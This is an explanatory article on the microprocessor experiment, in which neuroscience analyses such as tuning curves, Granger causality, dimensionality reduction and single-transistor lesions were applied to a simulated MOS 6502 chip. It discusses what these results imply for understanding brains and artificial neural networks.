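# Can recordings of activity explain how a system computes? The microprocessor experiment and its lessons for interpreting neural networks

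## The question, the chip and what would count as understanding it

Neuroscientists learn about brains largely by recording their activity. They place electrodes near cells, scan blood flow or track many neurons at once, then look for patterns that link the activity to what an animal sees or does. Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind current AI systems, do something similar when they relate a network's internal numbers to its inputs and outputs. Both practices raise the question of whether someone with complete recordings of a computing system could work out how it computes.

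Nobody can check an explanation of how a brain works against a known correct one. Eric Jonas, a computer scientist, and Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist, therefore turned to a system that engineers understand in full. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they applied the standard analyses of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor from the 1970s. The results looked much like results from brains and fell well short of explaining how the chip works. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes the problem behind the project as circular. Neuroscientists cannot tell whether their algorithms are useful without the right data, or whether the data are useful without tested algorithms. They can break this circle by testing the algorithms on a system with a ground truth, meaning independently known facts about how it works.

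### Correlation, causal map and mechanism

Central heating illustrates three different things one can learn about a system. Someone who only watches will notice that the boiler hums and its small red lamp glows when the radiators warm up. This is correlational measurement, which means recording a system's activity without changing it and relating that activity to inputs, outputs or other activity. Watching gives little indication that the lamp, although it tracks the heating perfectly, contributes nothing to it.

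Someone who disconnects parts learns more. The house stays warm when the lamp is disconnected. Without the pump, the boiler fires but the radiators stay cold, and without the thermostat, the boiler never fires. Each disconnection is an intervention, or perturbation, which means setting, removing or replacing a part or signal and observing what changes. Enough interventions produce a causal map, a list of which parts affect which others. Here the thermostat affects the boiler, and the boiler and the pump affect the radiators.

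The map doesn't show what the thermostat does, which is to compare the air temperature with the setting on its dial and close a switch when the air is colder. Someone who knows this can predict that a hot lamp placed under the thermostat will leave the rest of the house cold, even if nobody has tried it. Mechanistic understanding means an account of the parts, what each does and how they interact to produce the behaviour, that is good enough to predict the effects of new changes.

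The difference between a causal map and a mechanism matters because neuroscientists value interventions highly. *Neuroscience needs behavior* (Krakauer and colleagues, 2017) argues that causal manipulation alone cannot give a full understanding of the brain's role in behaviour. Different circuits can produce the same behaviour, and one circuit can produce several behaviours. Likewise, the arrow on the heating map would be the same if a simple timer replaced the thermostat.

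### Neurons, field potentials and network units

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells across junctions called synapses and fires a brief electrical pulse, or spike, when those signals excite it enough. An electrode close to a neuron can pick up its individual spikes. The local field potential (LFP) is a coarser signal, the summed electrical activity of many cells near an electrode. An oscillation is a rhythmic rise and fall in such a signal, described by its frequency and strength. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them.

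Artificial networks have units in place of neurons, and these are far simpler. In the image networks that Yamins and DiCarlo (2016), in *Using goal-driven deep learning models to understand sensory cortex*, describe, the basic operation has two steps. The network multiplies a patch of the input, number by number, with a template and adds up the products, and it then passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ has the activation

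a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Training sets the unit's weights, w, which then stay fixed, while the activation, a, changes with the input. Weights correspond roughly to a brain's wiring, and activations to its recorded activity. Anyone with the network's files can read both exactly, which no one can do with a brain.

### How the MOS 6502 works

The American company MOS Technology launched the 6502 in 1975. The Apple I ran on it, and the Atari Video Computer System, a game console, used a nearly identical version, the 6507. The chip handles one byte at a time. A byte is eight binary digits (bits), enough to represent any whole number from 0 to 255.

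The chip's basic part is the transistor, which here acts as a switch. A high voltage on one of its three terminals lets current pass between the other two, and a low voltage blocks it. High voltage stands for 1 and low voltage for 0. A few transistors together make a logic gate, a small circuit whose output depends in a fixed way on its inputs. In a NAND gate, for instance, two transistors are connected in series between the output wire and ground, while another component pulls the output up to 1. Both transistors conduct only when both inputs are 1, and this pulls the output down to 0. An AND gate outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, an OR gate when at least one is, and an XOR gate when exactly one is.

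Gates in turn make a one-bit adder, which performs one column of a written addition. It takes a digit from each of the two numbers, A and B, and a carry from the column to the right, C. It gives a sum digit S and a carry C′ for the column to the left:

S = A XOR B XOR C

C′ = (A AND B) OR (C AND (A XOR B))

Eight such columns add two bytes. They are part of the arithmetic logic unit (ALU), which does the chip's arithmetic and logical operations.

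Between operations, the chip keeps the numbers in registers, which are small internal stores. The accumulator is used most, since it typically supplies the ALU's first number and receives the result, as masswerk's *6502 Instruction Set* explains. A status register holds single-bit flags, including the carry from the last addition. The program counter holds the memory address of the next byte to fetch.

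The instruction decoder determines which of these parts work together at any moment. According to NESdev Wiki's *6502 Timing States*, it combines the bits of the current instruction with a time code that marks how far execution has got. Its outputs feed further control logic, which connects and disconnects the registers, the ALU and the shared wires (buses) that run between them. A clock coordinates these steps. According to NESdev Wiki's *6502 datapath*, each clock cycle has two phases, and the chip latches its control signals, holding them steady, during phase 2. Much of the chip's activity therefore has a rhythm, whatever program is running.

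### One addition, from instruction to stored result

A program is a list of bytes in memory, outside the processor. The chip runs it by repeatedly fetching an instruction, decoding it and executing it. The program below, adapted from Northern Illinois University's *Datapath*, adds two numbers and stores the sum. Addresses and bytes are in hexadecimal (base 16), so 23 means 35 in decimal. In this example, address 2043 initially holds the number 3 and the carry flag is 0.

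| Instruction | Bytes in memory | Clock cycles | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDA #$23 | A9 23 | 2 | Loads 35 into the accumulator |
| ADC $2043 | 6D 43 20 | 4 | Adds the number at address 2043, plus the carry flag |
| STA $2044 | 8D 44 20 | 4 | Stores the accumulator at address 2044 |

The chip puts the value of the program counter on its address wires, memory returns the byte A9, and the counter goes up by one. The decoder responds to A9 by routing the next byte, 35, into the accumulator. The following fetch brings in 6D. This instruction needs an address, so the chip spends two cycles fetching the address's two halves, lower half first, and a further cycle reading the 3 at address 2043. Control signals then connect the accumulator to one input of the ALU and the new byte to the other, and the adder produces

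00100011 + 00000011 = 00100110

or 35 + 3 = 38. In the rightmost column 1 + 1 gives 0 and a carry. In the next, 1 + 1 plus the carry gives 1 and another carry, which becomes the 1 in the third column. The sum returns to the accumulator, and the carry out of the leftmost column, here 0, goes to the carry flag. Some of this overlaps with the fetching of the next instruction, 8D, which makes the chip fetch the address 2044, switch its read-write signal to "write" and send out the contents of the accumulator. Memory now holds 38. The job has taken ten clock cycles, or ten millionths of a second at a clock rate of 1 MHz.

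Any method for explaining the chip should lead towards this answer. The answer hardly mentions individual transistors because, as Jonas and Kording point out, the useful description is in terms of modules such as registers, each made of many transistors. It also doesn't mention what the program is for, since every game and spreadsheet uses the same adder.

### Two standards of understanding

Jonas and Kording draw on the vision scientist David Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) separates three levels at which one can understand an information-processing system. The computational level is the problem the system solves, here adding two bytes and a carry. The algorithmic level is the procedure, here working column by column from right to left and carrying. The implementation level is the physical parts, here gates and transistors. The levels are partly independent. A chip could find the same sum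 by looking it up in a stored table, and a child could follow the column procedure with a pencil. A full record of voltages describes the implementation, and an analyst would still have to infer the procedure and the problem from it.

*Archaeology*'s *"Digital archaeologists" excavate the microprocessor* reports that Bill Mensch, one of the main designers of the 6502, calls himself a "tall, thin man". Chip engineers use the term for someone who has mastered everything from silicon to system.

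The other, more practical standard is that a person understands something if they can fix it. Jonas and Kording take this from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik and add a version for a single region of a brain or chip. Someone understands the region if they can describe its inputs, outputs and the transformation between them so accurately that a synthetic part could replace it.

### The idea before 2017

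The thought experiment of applying neuroscience to a computer is older than Jonas and Kording's study of the 6502. They list four earlier mentions, the oldest being Mel's *In the brain, the model is the goal* (2000), but their main inspiration was about a radio.

Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, applied the approach of cell biology to a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components. He was following a school mathematics teacher's advice to test an approach on a problem with a known solution. His imaginary biologists buy many identical radios, sort the parts by colour and shape, and remove them one at a time. One researcher finds that the music stops without a certain wire, which leads to a long metal object, named the Most Important Component. A rival finds radios that play well without that object but need another one, made of graphite. They disagree until somebody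 discovers a switch that determines which of the two the radio needs. The two objects are evidently aerials. The removal experiments are all sound and together produce a causal map, but none of them shows what the objects are.

Lazebnik concedes that such a map is sometimes enough for a repair. If one part is burnt, replacing it will probably bring back the music, so being able to fix a radio is a weaker test of understanding than it first appears. A radio whose adjustable parts are out of tune is harder to fix, because the fault doesn't show in how the parts look or how they are connected. An engineer could still fix it, which Lazebnik attributes to the language engineers use. Circuit diagrams follow fixed rules and give the value of each component, so engineers can calculate with them, while biologists' arrow diagrams seldom allow a clear prediction. The letter is satire and reports no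 experiment. Its lasting contribution was the idea of trying a field's methods on something that other people already understand.

Marom, Meir and colleagues (2009) supplied real data in *On the precarious path of reverse neuro-engineering*. They built a Lego robot with two ultrasonic "eyes", each of which triggered electrical stimulation at its own site in a dish of living cortical neurons. A program used only the order in which eight neurons fired their first spikes to decide which eye had triggered the response, then steered the robot accordingly. The robot avoided obstacles throughout a 1,500-second run.

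Marom and colleagues then tested a hypothesis they knew was wrong, that the network signals the side of the obstacle through its overall firing rate. They ignored which neurons had fired, counted only the total spikes in each short time window, and trained a classifier on 80 per cent of the data. On the remaining data it identified the correct eye with an accuracy of about 0.9. The steering program never used the total spike count, though many physiologists would take this result to mean that they had found the neural code. Successful prediction shows that a signal carries information, but not that the system uses it. The ground truth in this experiment is limited, because Marom and colleagues had designed the step from spikes to wheels but not the network in the dish.

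*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) is another fictional account, in which researchers apply the methods of neuroscience to computers one by one. Brown credits the scene to a 2012 article by Carandini. One researcher puts an EEG cap, which holds electrodes for recording through the scalp, on a computer's motherboard and finds high-frequency activity near the disk controller whenever the computer uses its disk. Others take thermal images of the parts and identify the processor as a "hub". A physiologist lowers an electrode into the arithmetic circuits and claims to have found an area for numbers. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammers and shows that video output requires the video card.

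Most of the findings in the tale are true, and some are useful. The heat researchers, for example, learn to diagnose broken disk controllers. Brown complains that the researchers have replaced the question "how does it work?" with the question of which regions are active during which task. As a remedy, Brown proposes a shared mechanistic theory and enough training in modelling for experimenters to use it. But Brown invented the findings, so the tale cannot show what the methods would find in a real computer. Testing that required a computer in which every part could be recorded.

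### Rebuilding the chip from photographs

Greg James, Barry Silverman and Brian Silverman had already built one to preserve a classic processor, whose designers had laid it out by hand and left no digital version. *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action* (James, Silverman and Silverman, 2010) describes how they photographed the chip's surface through a microscope, stripped the chip down to the silicon substrate and photographed it again. From the two images they drew every wire and region as a polygon, layer by layer. They then used simple rules about which shapes overlap to derive the netlist, the full list of components and connections, which is the chip's counterpart of a connectome. They made 8 errors in more than 20,000 components and corrected each as they went.

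According to the slides for their talk, James and colleagues removed the chip's packaging with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the surface in 72 overlapping shots totalling 342 megapixels, and spent a month on the drawing. Jonas and Kording credit computer vision with part of the tracing, but the team reports on its website, Visual6502 (2010), that cleaning up the output of automatic tracing was more work than drawing the shapes properly by hand.

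The netlist contains 3,510 switching transistors. The team inferred another 1,018, which hold wires at 1 by default, from the circuit layout. A program runs the simulated chip by supplying the contents of memory and flipping a single bit, the clock input, back and forth. The wiring determines everything else. The team mapped the Atari's graphics chip in the same way, and the two simulated chips together produced the pictures of Space Invaders and Pitfall. According to the slides, all this worked "without having to know a thing about CPU instructions".

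Brown paraphrases the physicist Richard Feynman as saying that people who cannot recreate a thing have perhaps not understood it. But recreating a thing does not prove that one understands it. Here a team recreated every switch in a processor by a procedure that did not require knowing what a register or an adder does.

Jonas and Kording ran an optimised version of the simulator on three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which they treated as three behaviours of one animal. It computed 1,000 clock cycles per second, roughly a thousandth of the real chip's speed. This was too slow for anyone to play, so each "behaviour" was just the game starting up and drawing its first images. They had the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. The recordings contained no noise because the chip is deterministic. They could also switch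 any transistor on or off.

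## What recordings of the chip showed

At every step of the simulation, each transistor is either on or off. Most methods in neuroscience take spikes as input, so Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike. Plotted over time, the switching of ten transistors looked much like the firing of neurons, although Jonas and Kording had picked those ten because their rates varied enough. They concede that the conversion may create artefacts, but reply that the spike is itself a simplified description of what a neuron does.

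The recordings cover little of what the chip can do, because a game starts by clearing part of the memory before it draws anything. James (2014) reports in *Sim2600* that the first visible pixels often appear only after 10,000 half-clocks (half clock cycles). Jonas and Kording also tried a fourth game, Asteroids, but kept only the three that reliably produced images. Asteroids shows nothing until someone presses the console's reset switch, and James's simulator did not include the console's switches.

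The data are also more repetitive than the rate of 1.5 gigabytes per second suggests. Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, used the same simulator and found that many transistors go through nearly identical states over short periods. After removing duplicates, they counted about 36,000 pairs of transistors in the first 128 half-clocks, which implies that the 3,510 transistors produced only a few hundred distinct traces.

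### Transistors tuned to brightness

A tuning curve plots a unit's average activity against some property of the input or output. For example, researchers call a neuron in the visual cortex tuned to a particular angle if it fires most when the animal sees a bar at that angle. Jonas and Kording plotted each transistor's activity against the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. For every pixel, they counted each transistor's spikes over the previous 100 time steps, then averaged these counts for each level of brightness. They used Space Invaders because its pixels covered the few available levels most evenly.

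A few transistors were strongly tuned to the pixel's brightness. Some had a single smooth peak, with most activity at one brightness and less on either side, while others had more complicated curves. Jonas and Kording sorted the two types by eye. A neuroscientist who found a single-peaked curve in a visual area would probably conclude that the unit helps to represent brightness. Jonas and Kording show five tuned transistors, and they know from the chip's design that none has a direct role in the pixel's brightness.

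The way the console draws its picture helps explain such tuning. The processor writes a code for colour and brightness into the separate graphics chip, which keeps using that code until the processor sends another. Meanwhile the processor counts lines, works out where objects should appear and does other jobs. If a time step is one half-clock, the console draws up to 150 pixels, almost a full line, in 100 steps. The spike count for one pixel then reflects whatever the program was doing over most of a line.

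Jonas and Kording suspect that the tuning comes from differences between stages of the game. A program may run one stretch of code while it draws a row of bright figures and another while it draws an empty background. If the first stretch happens to do more additions, transistors in the adder will look tuned to brightness. They point out that a neuron can show tuning whether it performs a calculation or lies upstream or downstream of it. With the chip, the transistors' activity and the brightness may simply both depend on the point the program has reached.

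A better choice of variable would have helped. In the slides for a talk, *What kinds of algorithms would it take for a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor?*, Kording attributes the failure to having no understanding of "instructions" and proposes running many programs and relating the activity to the instructions. That should work fairly well for the decoder, whose outputs depend on the current instruction. But a researcher would have to suspect that the chip has instructions before plotting anything against them, and someone watching the screen would first try a variable like brightness.

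### Weak pairs and strong groups

Tuning curves describe each transistor separately. To see how transistors behave together, Jonas and Kording used spike-word analysis, which divides time into short bins and records a 1 for each unit that spikes in a bin and a 0 for each that doesn't. They applied it to the first 100 milliseconds of Space Invaders, using 64 randomly chosen transistors with spike rates close to the chip's average. Each bin therefore produced a "word" of 64 digits.

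The 64 transistors were strongly coordinated as a group, even though most pairs showed very weak correlations or none. Jonas and Kording tested whether the transistors acted independently by shuffling the transistor labels. If the transistors had been independent, shuffling would not have changed how many spikes each word contained, but it made a large difference.

A little algebra shows how both results can hold. Let N be the number of spikes in a word of n units. If each unit's activity has variance v, and each pair of units has correlation ρ, then

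Var(N) = n v [1 + (n − 1) ρ]

If the units are independent, ρ = 0 and the bracket equals 1. With 64 units and a correlation of only 0.05 in every pair, the bracket equals 4.15, so the variance of the total is more than four times what it would be for independent units. The correlations are small, but they add up over 2,016 pairs. The larger variance makes words with very many or very few spikes much more common.

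Neurons behave similarly. In *Searching for Collective Behavior in a Large Network of Sensory Neurons*, Tkačik, Marre and colleagues (2014) studied up to 120 neurons in the salamander retina as it responded to natural movies. Treating the neurons as independent units with small corrections failed for groups of as few as ten. Neuroscientists often expect such statistics to reveal how neurons interact.

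The chip's transistors interact very simply, by switching connections on and off, yet they produce word statistics that Jonas and Kording call remarkably similar to those of neurons. Group structure can arise even when the recorded units don't influence one another. In *A Simple Mechanism for Beyond-Pairwise Correlations in Integrate-and-Fire Neurons*, Leen and Shea-Brown (2015) analysed model neurons that add up their input and fire when the total reaches a threshold. A fluctuating input common to all the neurons was enough to produce strong group correlations, including some that could not be predicted from correlations between pairs. The chip has many common inputs, since the clock and the control signals each reach large numbers of transistors. The spike words show that something coordinates the 64 transistors, but this would be equally true of an adder, a counter or a decoder.

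### Rhythms in regional activity

Jonas and Kording built a counterpart of the local field potential (LFP) from the chip's activity while it ran Donkey Kong. They chose five sites on the chip, two in the decoder and one each in the status flags, the registers and the accumulator. For each site, they summed the switching of all transistors, weighted by distance using a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 500 micrometres. A transistor 500 micrometres from the centre counts 61 per cent as much as one at the centre, and one twice as far away counts 14 per cent. The chip is only a few millimetres across, so the signal labelled "accumulator" also includes activity from neighbouring parts. They then smoothed each signal over four time steps and calculated its power, or strength, at each frequency.

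The resulting traces looked rather like recordings from a brain. Power fell as frequency rose, roughly following a power law, which means that the power P at frequency f is proportional to

1 / f^α

for some constant α. On top of this general decline, each region had its own rhythms, frequencies at which its activity was especially strong.

Many neuroscientists would find both features meaningful. They often take a power law as a sign of self-organised criticality, in which a system settles by itself at the border between activity that dies out and activity that grows out of control. The standard example is a growing sandpile, which settles at the slope where avalanches of every size occur. Neuroscientists also take regional rhythms as clues to what a region computes and how it communicates with others.

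Criticality is a poor description of a processor with fixed wiring, and the power spectrum is weak evidence for it. Jonas and Kording analysed the signals in windows of 256 samples, so the highest frequency they could measure was only 128 times the lowest. Over such a short range, many curves look roughly like a power law. The smoothing also removed some of the fastest fluctuations, which by itself reduces the power at high frequencies.

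The variety of frequencies surprised Jonas and Kording, who expected the chip's spectrum to have much sharper peaks. Researchers often use the spread of frequencies in a brain signal to infer the underlying biology, such as the mix of chemical messengers, but the chip produced a similarly rich spectrum with a single type of switch.

Jonas and Kording call the specific frequencies and locations of the chip's rhythms epiphenomena, meaning by-products that don't contribute to the computation. Suppose, for example, that a program clears memory with a loop that stores a zero, moves to the next address and jumps back, taking nine clock cycles each time. At a clock rate of 1 MHz, the decoder and the address wires repeat the same pattern about 111,000 times a second. If the programmer adds a two-cycle instruction that does nothing, the rhythm slows to about 91,000 repetitions a second, but the program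 still clears the memory.

Other rhythms come from outside the chip. A television draws the console's picture line by line, and each line lasts 76 of the processor's clock cycles. Programs have to synchronize with the lines, so much of the processor's work repeats about 15,700 times a second. An analyst who found this frequency in the accumulator, without knowing that it comes from the design of television sets, could spend a long time looking for its function in the chip.

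The experiment's best support for the by-product view comes from recordings of all 3,510 transistors. Their overall activity had a visible periodicity that differed from game to game. The transistors and wires were the same in all three games, so the differences must come from the programs. The chip's construction also supports this view, because the regional sum exists only in the analysis and no transistor receives it as an input. A rhythm in the sum can therefore have an effect only through the individual transistors that make up the sum.

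Jonas and Kording infer from the chip's design that the rhythms are by-products, but they do not trace particular peaks to particular stretches of code. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* goes further and describes the oscillations as irrelevant to how the chip operates, which is a little too strong. A loop's rhythm is a consequence of the computation, and an analyst could probably use it to tell which game is running or when a program moves from one loop to the next. But it gives almost no help in explaining how the chip adds two numbers.

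### Links between regions

A neuroscientist with recordings from several regions would also want to know which region influences which. Jonas and Kording applied Granger causality to the five regional signals. This is a statistical test of whether one signal's past improves the prediction of another's future. They used the conditional version, which also takes the other recorded regions into account, so that a link between two regions is less likely to be an indirect effect of a third. For each game, they cut the signals into 100 one-millisecond trials and based each prediction on the previous 20 time steps.

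The analysis produced a diagram of arrows between regions, like those common in brain research. Because the chip's design is known, researchers can check whether each arrow is correct.

| Link | Result of the analysis | On the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder to status flags | Found | Correct |
| Decoder to registers | Found | Correct: the decoder's outputs help control the registers |
| Registers to accumulator | Found | Correct |
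| Between the two parts of the decoder | Found in Donkey Kong | Wrong: the two parts decode independently |
| Accumulator to registers | Missing in Pitfall | Wrong: the accumulator does affect the registers |

The diagram has three correct arrows and one false one, which is a better result than the experiment's reputation suggests. Someone who knew nothing about processors would learn from the correct arrows that the decoder influences the parts that hold data, which is important. But they couldn't tell from the diagram that these arrows are more reliable than the false one.

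Each of the two errors appeared in only one game, although the wiring never changed. Pitfall may have made little use of the path from the accumulator to the registers during the tenth of a second that the trials covered, in which case the recordings would contain little evidence of it. The false link in the decoder could have arisen because both parts receive the same instruction. If one part tends to respond slightly earlier, its activity will help predict the other's without influencing it.

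Even a perfect diagram would show only causal links among five large regions. It would have an arrow from the registers to the accumulator, but it would not show that numbers travel along it or that they pass through an adder on the way. Kording's slides suggest improvements for several of the methods the two researchers tried, but give "No idea!" as the answer to how one could make spike words, LFPs and Granger causality work.

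### Six components and 25 known signals

The last of the correlational analyses used every transistor at once. Nobody can make sense of 3,510 traces by looking at them, so neuroscientists with large recordings turn to dimensionality reduction, which replaces many signals with a few that capture most of the activity. Jonas and Kording used non-negative matrix factorization. It approximates the activity x of transistor i at time t as a weighted sum of a few shared time courses, h:

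xᵢ(t) ≈ wᵢ₁h₁(t) + wᵢ₂h₂(t) + … + wᵢ₆h₆(t)

The weights and time courses cannot be negative, so the components cannot cancel each other out. The algorithm searches for the values that minimize the total squared error. For 100,000 time steps, it replaces 351 million numbers with about 620,000.

The six components for Space Invaders had clear, repetitive time courses, and each involved a different set of transistors. To interpret them, Jonas and Kording correlated them with 25 signals on the chip with known purposes. One component closely followed the clock input, and another followed a clock output that rises when the input falls. A third followed the read-write line, which indicates whether the processor is fetching a byte from memory or storing one.

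When a component of brain activity matches a variable such as an animal's position, researchers usually conclude that the brain represents that variable. A similar conclusion about the chip would be true, because the clock and the read-write line are real signals with important functions. Someone new to processors could learn from these signals that the machine works in regular steps and exchanges data with a separate memory. Jonas and Kording find the match with the two-phase clock "quite interesting" but see no important insight into how the chip processes information.

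The analysis also recovered little that was hidden. Jonas and Kording say in their 2016 preprint that cheaper recording methods with fewer channels could probably have revealed the same signals, because these signals affect the whole chip. A hobbyist can measure all three on the metal pins of the chip's package without opening it. The simulation program supplies the clock input, so one of the six components largely reproduced a signal that the experimenters had put in.

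Some of the neatness came from the researchers' choices. Jonas and Kording chose six components by hand because that number gave the most interpretable results. Six components and 25 signals allow 150 comparisons, and they show the particularly interpretable ones. They report these choices openly, and such choices are common in studies of brains, where nobody can check the outcome against a wiring diagram. In *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) later warned that dimensionality reduction optimises particular statistical features of the data and that the resulting simple picture can mislead.

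Better analyses might well have found more. Jonas and Kording call their use of the methods naïve and describe the tools as the classic ones that graduate students learn. They note that factorization into weighted sums misses nonlinear relations, which are common in a circuit made of switches, and ignores the hierarchy of transistors, gates and modules. Recording the start-up phase also limited the results, since an operation that the program never performs cannot appear in any component. In his slides, Kording calls for many more states of the chip, far more data and nonlinear methods. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about these five analyses as researchers ordinarily apply them, but much weaker evidence about what the best possible analysis could extract from the same recordings.

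### The clock, a rhythm the chip needs

Unlike the rhythms of program loops, the clock is necessary for the chip to work. *Inside the Intel 386 processor die* (Shirriff, 2023) explains the two-phase clock that the 6502 and many other processors use. The phases alternate, and each opens its own set of latches, circuits that let a value through while open and hold it while closed. Data can therefore advance only one stage at a time.

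Shirriff gives the example of a circuit that adds one to the accumulator. During one phase the old value passes through the adder, and during the other the result goes back into the accumulator. If both phases were on together, the result would run straight back into the adder, which would add one again and again. Different parts of the adder also work at different speeds, so the outcome would probably be garbage.

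The 6502 also depends on its clock for memory. Each latch is a single transistor, and while it is closed, the value is stored only as a small electric charge, which leaks away unless the next tick comes soon enough. According to 6502 Primer's *Clock Generation*, the original chip's registers lose their data when the clock runs much below 100 kHz.

If an experimenter slowed the clock far enough, the chip would lose its stored numbers and stop computing. Researchers who saw a result like this in a brain would have strong grounds to conclude that the rhythm is central to memory, and for the chip that conclusion would be correct. But the clock signal rises and falls in the same way whether the chip is adding 35 and 3 or drawing a jungle, so even a complete recording of it contains no information about which numbers the chip holds or what it does with them.

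Circuitry outside the chip sets the clock frequency, as *6502 Signal Description* notes. Within the hardware's limits, a slower clock makes a computation take longer but does not change the result. Later versions of the 6502 do not need a steady clock, because they keep their data while it is stopped. The 6502 Primer includes a circuit that advances such a chip by one cycle with each press of a button. The ten-cycle addition of 35 and 3 would take ten presses, at any intervals, and would still put 38 in memory.

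A strong oscillation in a recording could thus come from a loop that happens to take nine cycles or from a signal that every operation depends on. The spectrum gives the oscillation's frequency and strength but doesn't show which source produced it. To find out, a researcher has to know what receives the signal or see what happens when it stops. Whichever the source, the rhythm itself doesn't contain the rule for adding two numbers.

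## What breaking transistors and mapping the wiring showed

Besides recording from the chip, Jonas and Kording disabled its transistors one at a time, which researchers can rarely do with neurons, and used its wiring diagram to see how much they could learn from anatomy alone.

### One transistor at a time

In a lesion study, researchers disable a part to see which behaviour fails. Jonas and Kording lesioned the 3,510 switching transistors one at a time and started each of the three games on the damaged chip. They counted a game as lost if the chip did not draw the first frame.

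"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes the lesions as removals, but the experiment forced each transistor's input high, which left the switch permanently on. The same transistor can look vital or harmless depending on how the experimenter breaks it. A healthy NAND gate outputs 0 only when its inputs A and B are both 1. If A's transistor is missing, the output is always 1, so the gate is wrong only when both inputs are 1. If A's transistor is stuck on, the output no longer depends on A and is wrong only when A is 0 and B is 1.

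| Effect of the lesion | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three games start | 1,565 | 45% |
| One game fails | 186 | 5% |
| Two games fail | 200 | 6% |
| All three games fail | 1,560 | 44% |

Almost nine in ten transistors were needed either by every game or by none. The published counts add up to 3,511, which is one too many, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the argument.

"No effect" here means only that the game still started. A lesion that spoiled the colours or broke a later level would count as having no effect, and so would one in a circuit that none of the games uses while starting up. The two large groups also depend on the choice of games. Adding a fourth game could not enlarge either group, but it could shrink them if that game needed a transistor that the other three can do without, or started without one that the others all need.

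Identifying a fault from its symptom is also hard. If a console shows no picture, at least 1,560 different faults could be responsible. Neurologists have the same problem. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* describes how some researchers assumed that Broca's aphasia, a speech disorder, must come from damage to Broca's area because damage there causes speech difficulties. When a function depends on many regions, the symptom shows only that some part of the system is damaged.

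Jonas and Kording report only whether each game started after a lesion, not which other transistors changed, so their lesions did not produce a causal map of the chip's interior. Wang and Kording later perturbed the same chip to look for effects on other transistors.

### How an adder comes to look like a Donkey Kong part

Breaking any one of 186 transistors stopped only one game. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors implement simple functions, such as adders, that are not specific to any game. The result could be misread as evidence that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors.

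An invented example shows how the illusion can arise. Suppose that a stuck transistor holds one wire in the adder at 0, the wire that carries a 1 from the fourth column to the fifth. The chip still adds 35 and 3 correctly, because that sum has no carry at this point. But 35 + 13 goes wrong:

Healthy chip: 00100011 + 00001101 = 00110000, or 48

Damaged chip: 00100011 + 00001101 = 00100000, or 32

Now suppose that Donkey Kong, while starting up, adds 35 and 13 to find where a piece of data is stored in memory. The damaged chip reads from the wrong place, and the game crashes before it draws anything. Space Invaders and Pitfall happen to make no additions with a carry at this position until later, so both start normally. The lesion study lists the transistor as vital to Donkey Kong alone. If the programmer moved the data so that the sum became 35 + 3, the transistor would no longer be on the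 list.

"Necessary for Donkey Kong" thus describes a part in combination with one program and one test, while "carries a 1 from the fourth column to the fifth" describes what the part does in any program. Someone who knows that function can work out which programs will fail without the part, but a list of failed programs gives little help in identifying the function.

In an interview for Web of Stories, the psychologist Richard Gregory recalls making a similar point about radios. If a radio howls after someone takes out a part, it doesn't follow that the part was a howl suppressor. Removing the part creates a different system, in which the remaining parts work differently.

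Breaking one part at a time can also miss important parts, because the effect depends on what the remaining parts can do. If either of two circuits can do a job, breaking just one has no effect, so both look useless. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) followed up the chip study with a small network that played Space Invaders, averaging 337 points against 148 for random play. Silencing one of its neurons, along with all 11 of the neuron's connections, barely changed the score. Yet cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than any other single lesion.

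Fakhar and Hilgetag then lesioned many combinations of neurons and calculated how much each neuron added to the score on average, a measure known as the Shapley value. Two interchangeable circuits would share the credit equally under this measure. The neuron that had seemed unimportant now ranked as the most influential. Its rank didn't explain what it did, so they had to study how it and another neuron inhibited themselves and each other.

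### "Necessary and sufficient"

Neuroscientists often silence a group of neurons and call it necessary if a behaviour disappears, then activate the group and call it sufficient if the behaviour appears. In The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems*, Grace Lindsay gives the example of a brainstem region that researchers described as necessary and sufficient for the structure of mouse cries, although a mouse also needs lungs and vocal cords to cry. Her more serious objection is that activating a region may produce the behaviour only when the circuits downstream are in a particular state, which the experimenters usually haven't measured.

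Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary*, object that biologists misapply "necessary and sufficient", a term from formal logic. Logicians use it for conditions that define something. For example, a polygon is a square if and only if it has four equal sides and four equal angles. Experiments on neurons can't establish anything so strict, because nobody can test every other neuron and every other circumstance. The Yoshiharas propose "indispensable and inducing" instead. The Neurocritic (2018), in *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons*, says they accept only three command neurons (cells that can set off a whole behaviour) as meeting the strict criteria, one each in the lobster, the sea slug *Aplysia* and the fruit fly.

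Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, reply that biologists use the phrase as shorthand for the results of two experiments, and that nobody takes it to mean a gene could work alone in a test tube. But they concede that when researchers activate a group of neurons, the cells that trigger a behaviour may not be the ones whose silencing stops it.

Anderson and Sternberg distinguish between permissive and instructive parts. Petrol is permissive, since a car won't run without it but doesn't go faster on a full tank. The accelerator is instructive, because pressing it harder changes the speed. Removing either stops the car. Many of the 1,560 transistors that every game needs are probably more like petrol, for instance those that pass on the clock signal.

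Gomez-Marin goes further in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior* (2017), concluding that "to intervene is not to explain". An experiment that stops a behaviour shows how to block it in one task under one set of conditions. Gomez-Marin cites the microprocessor study as a warning against expecting unlimited data to supply the rest of the explanation.

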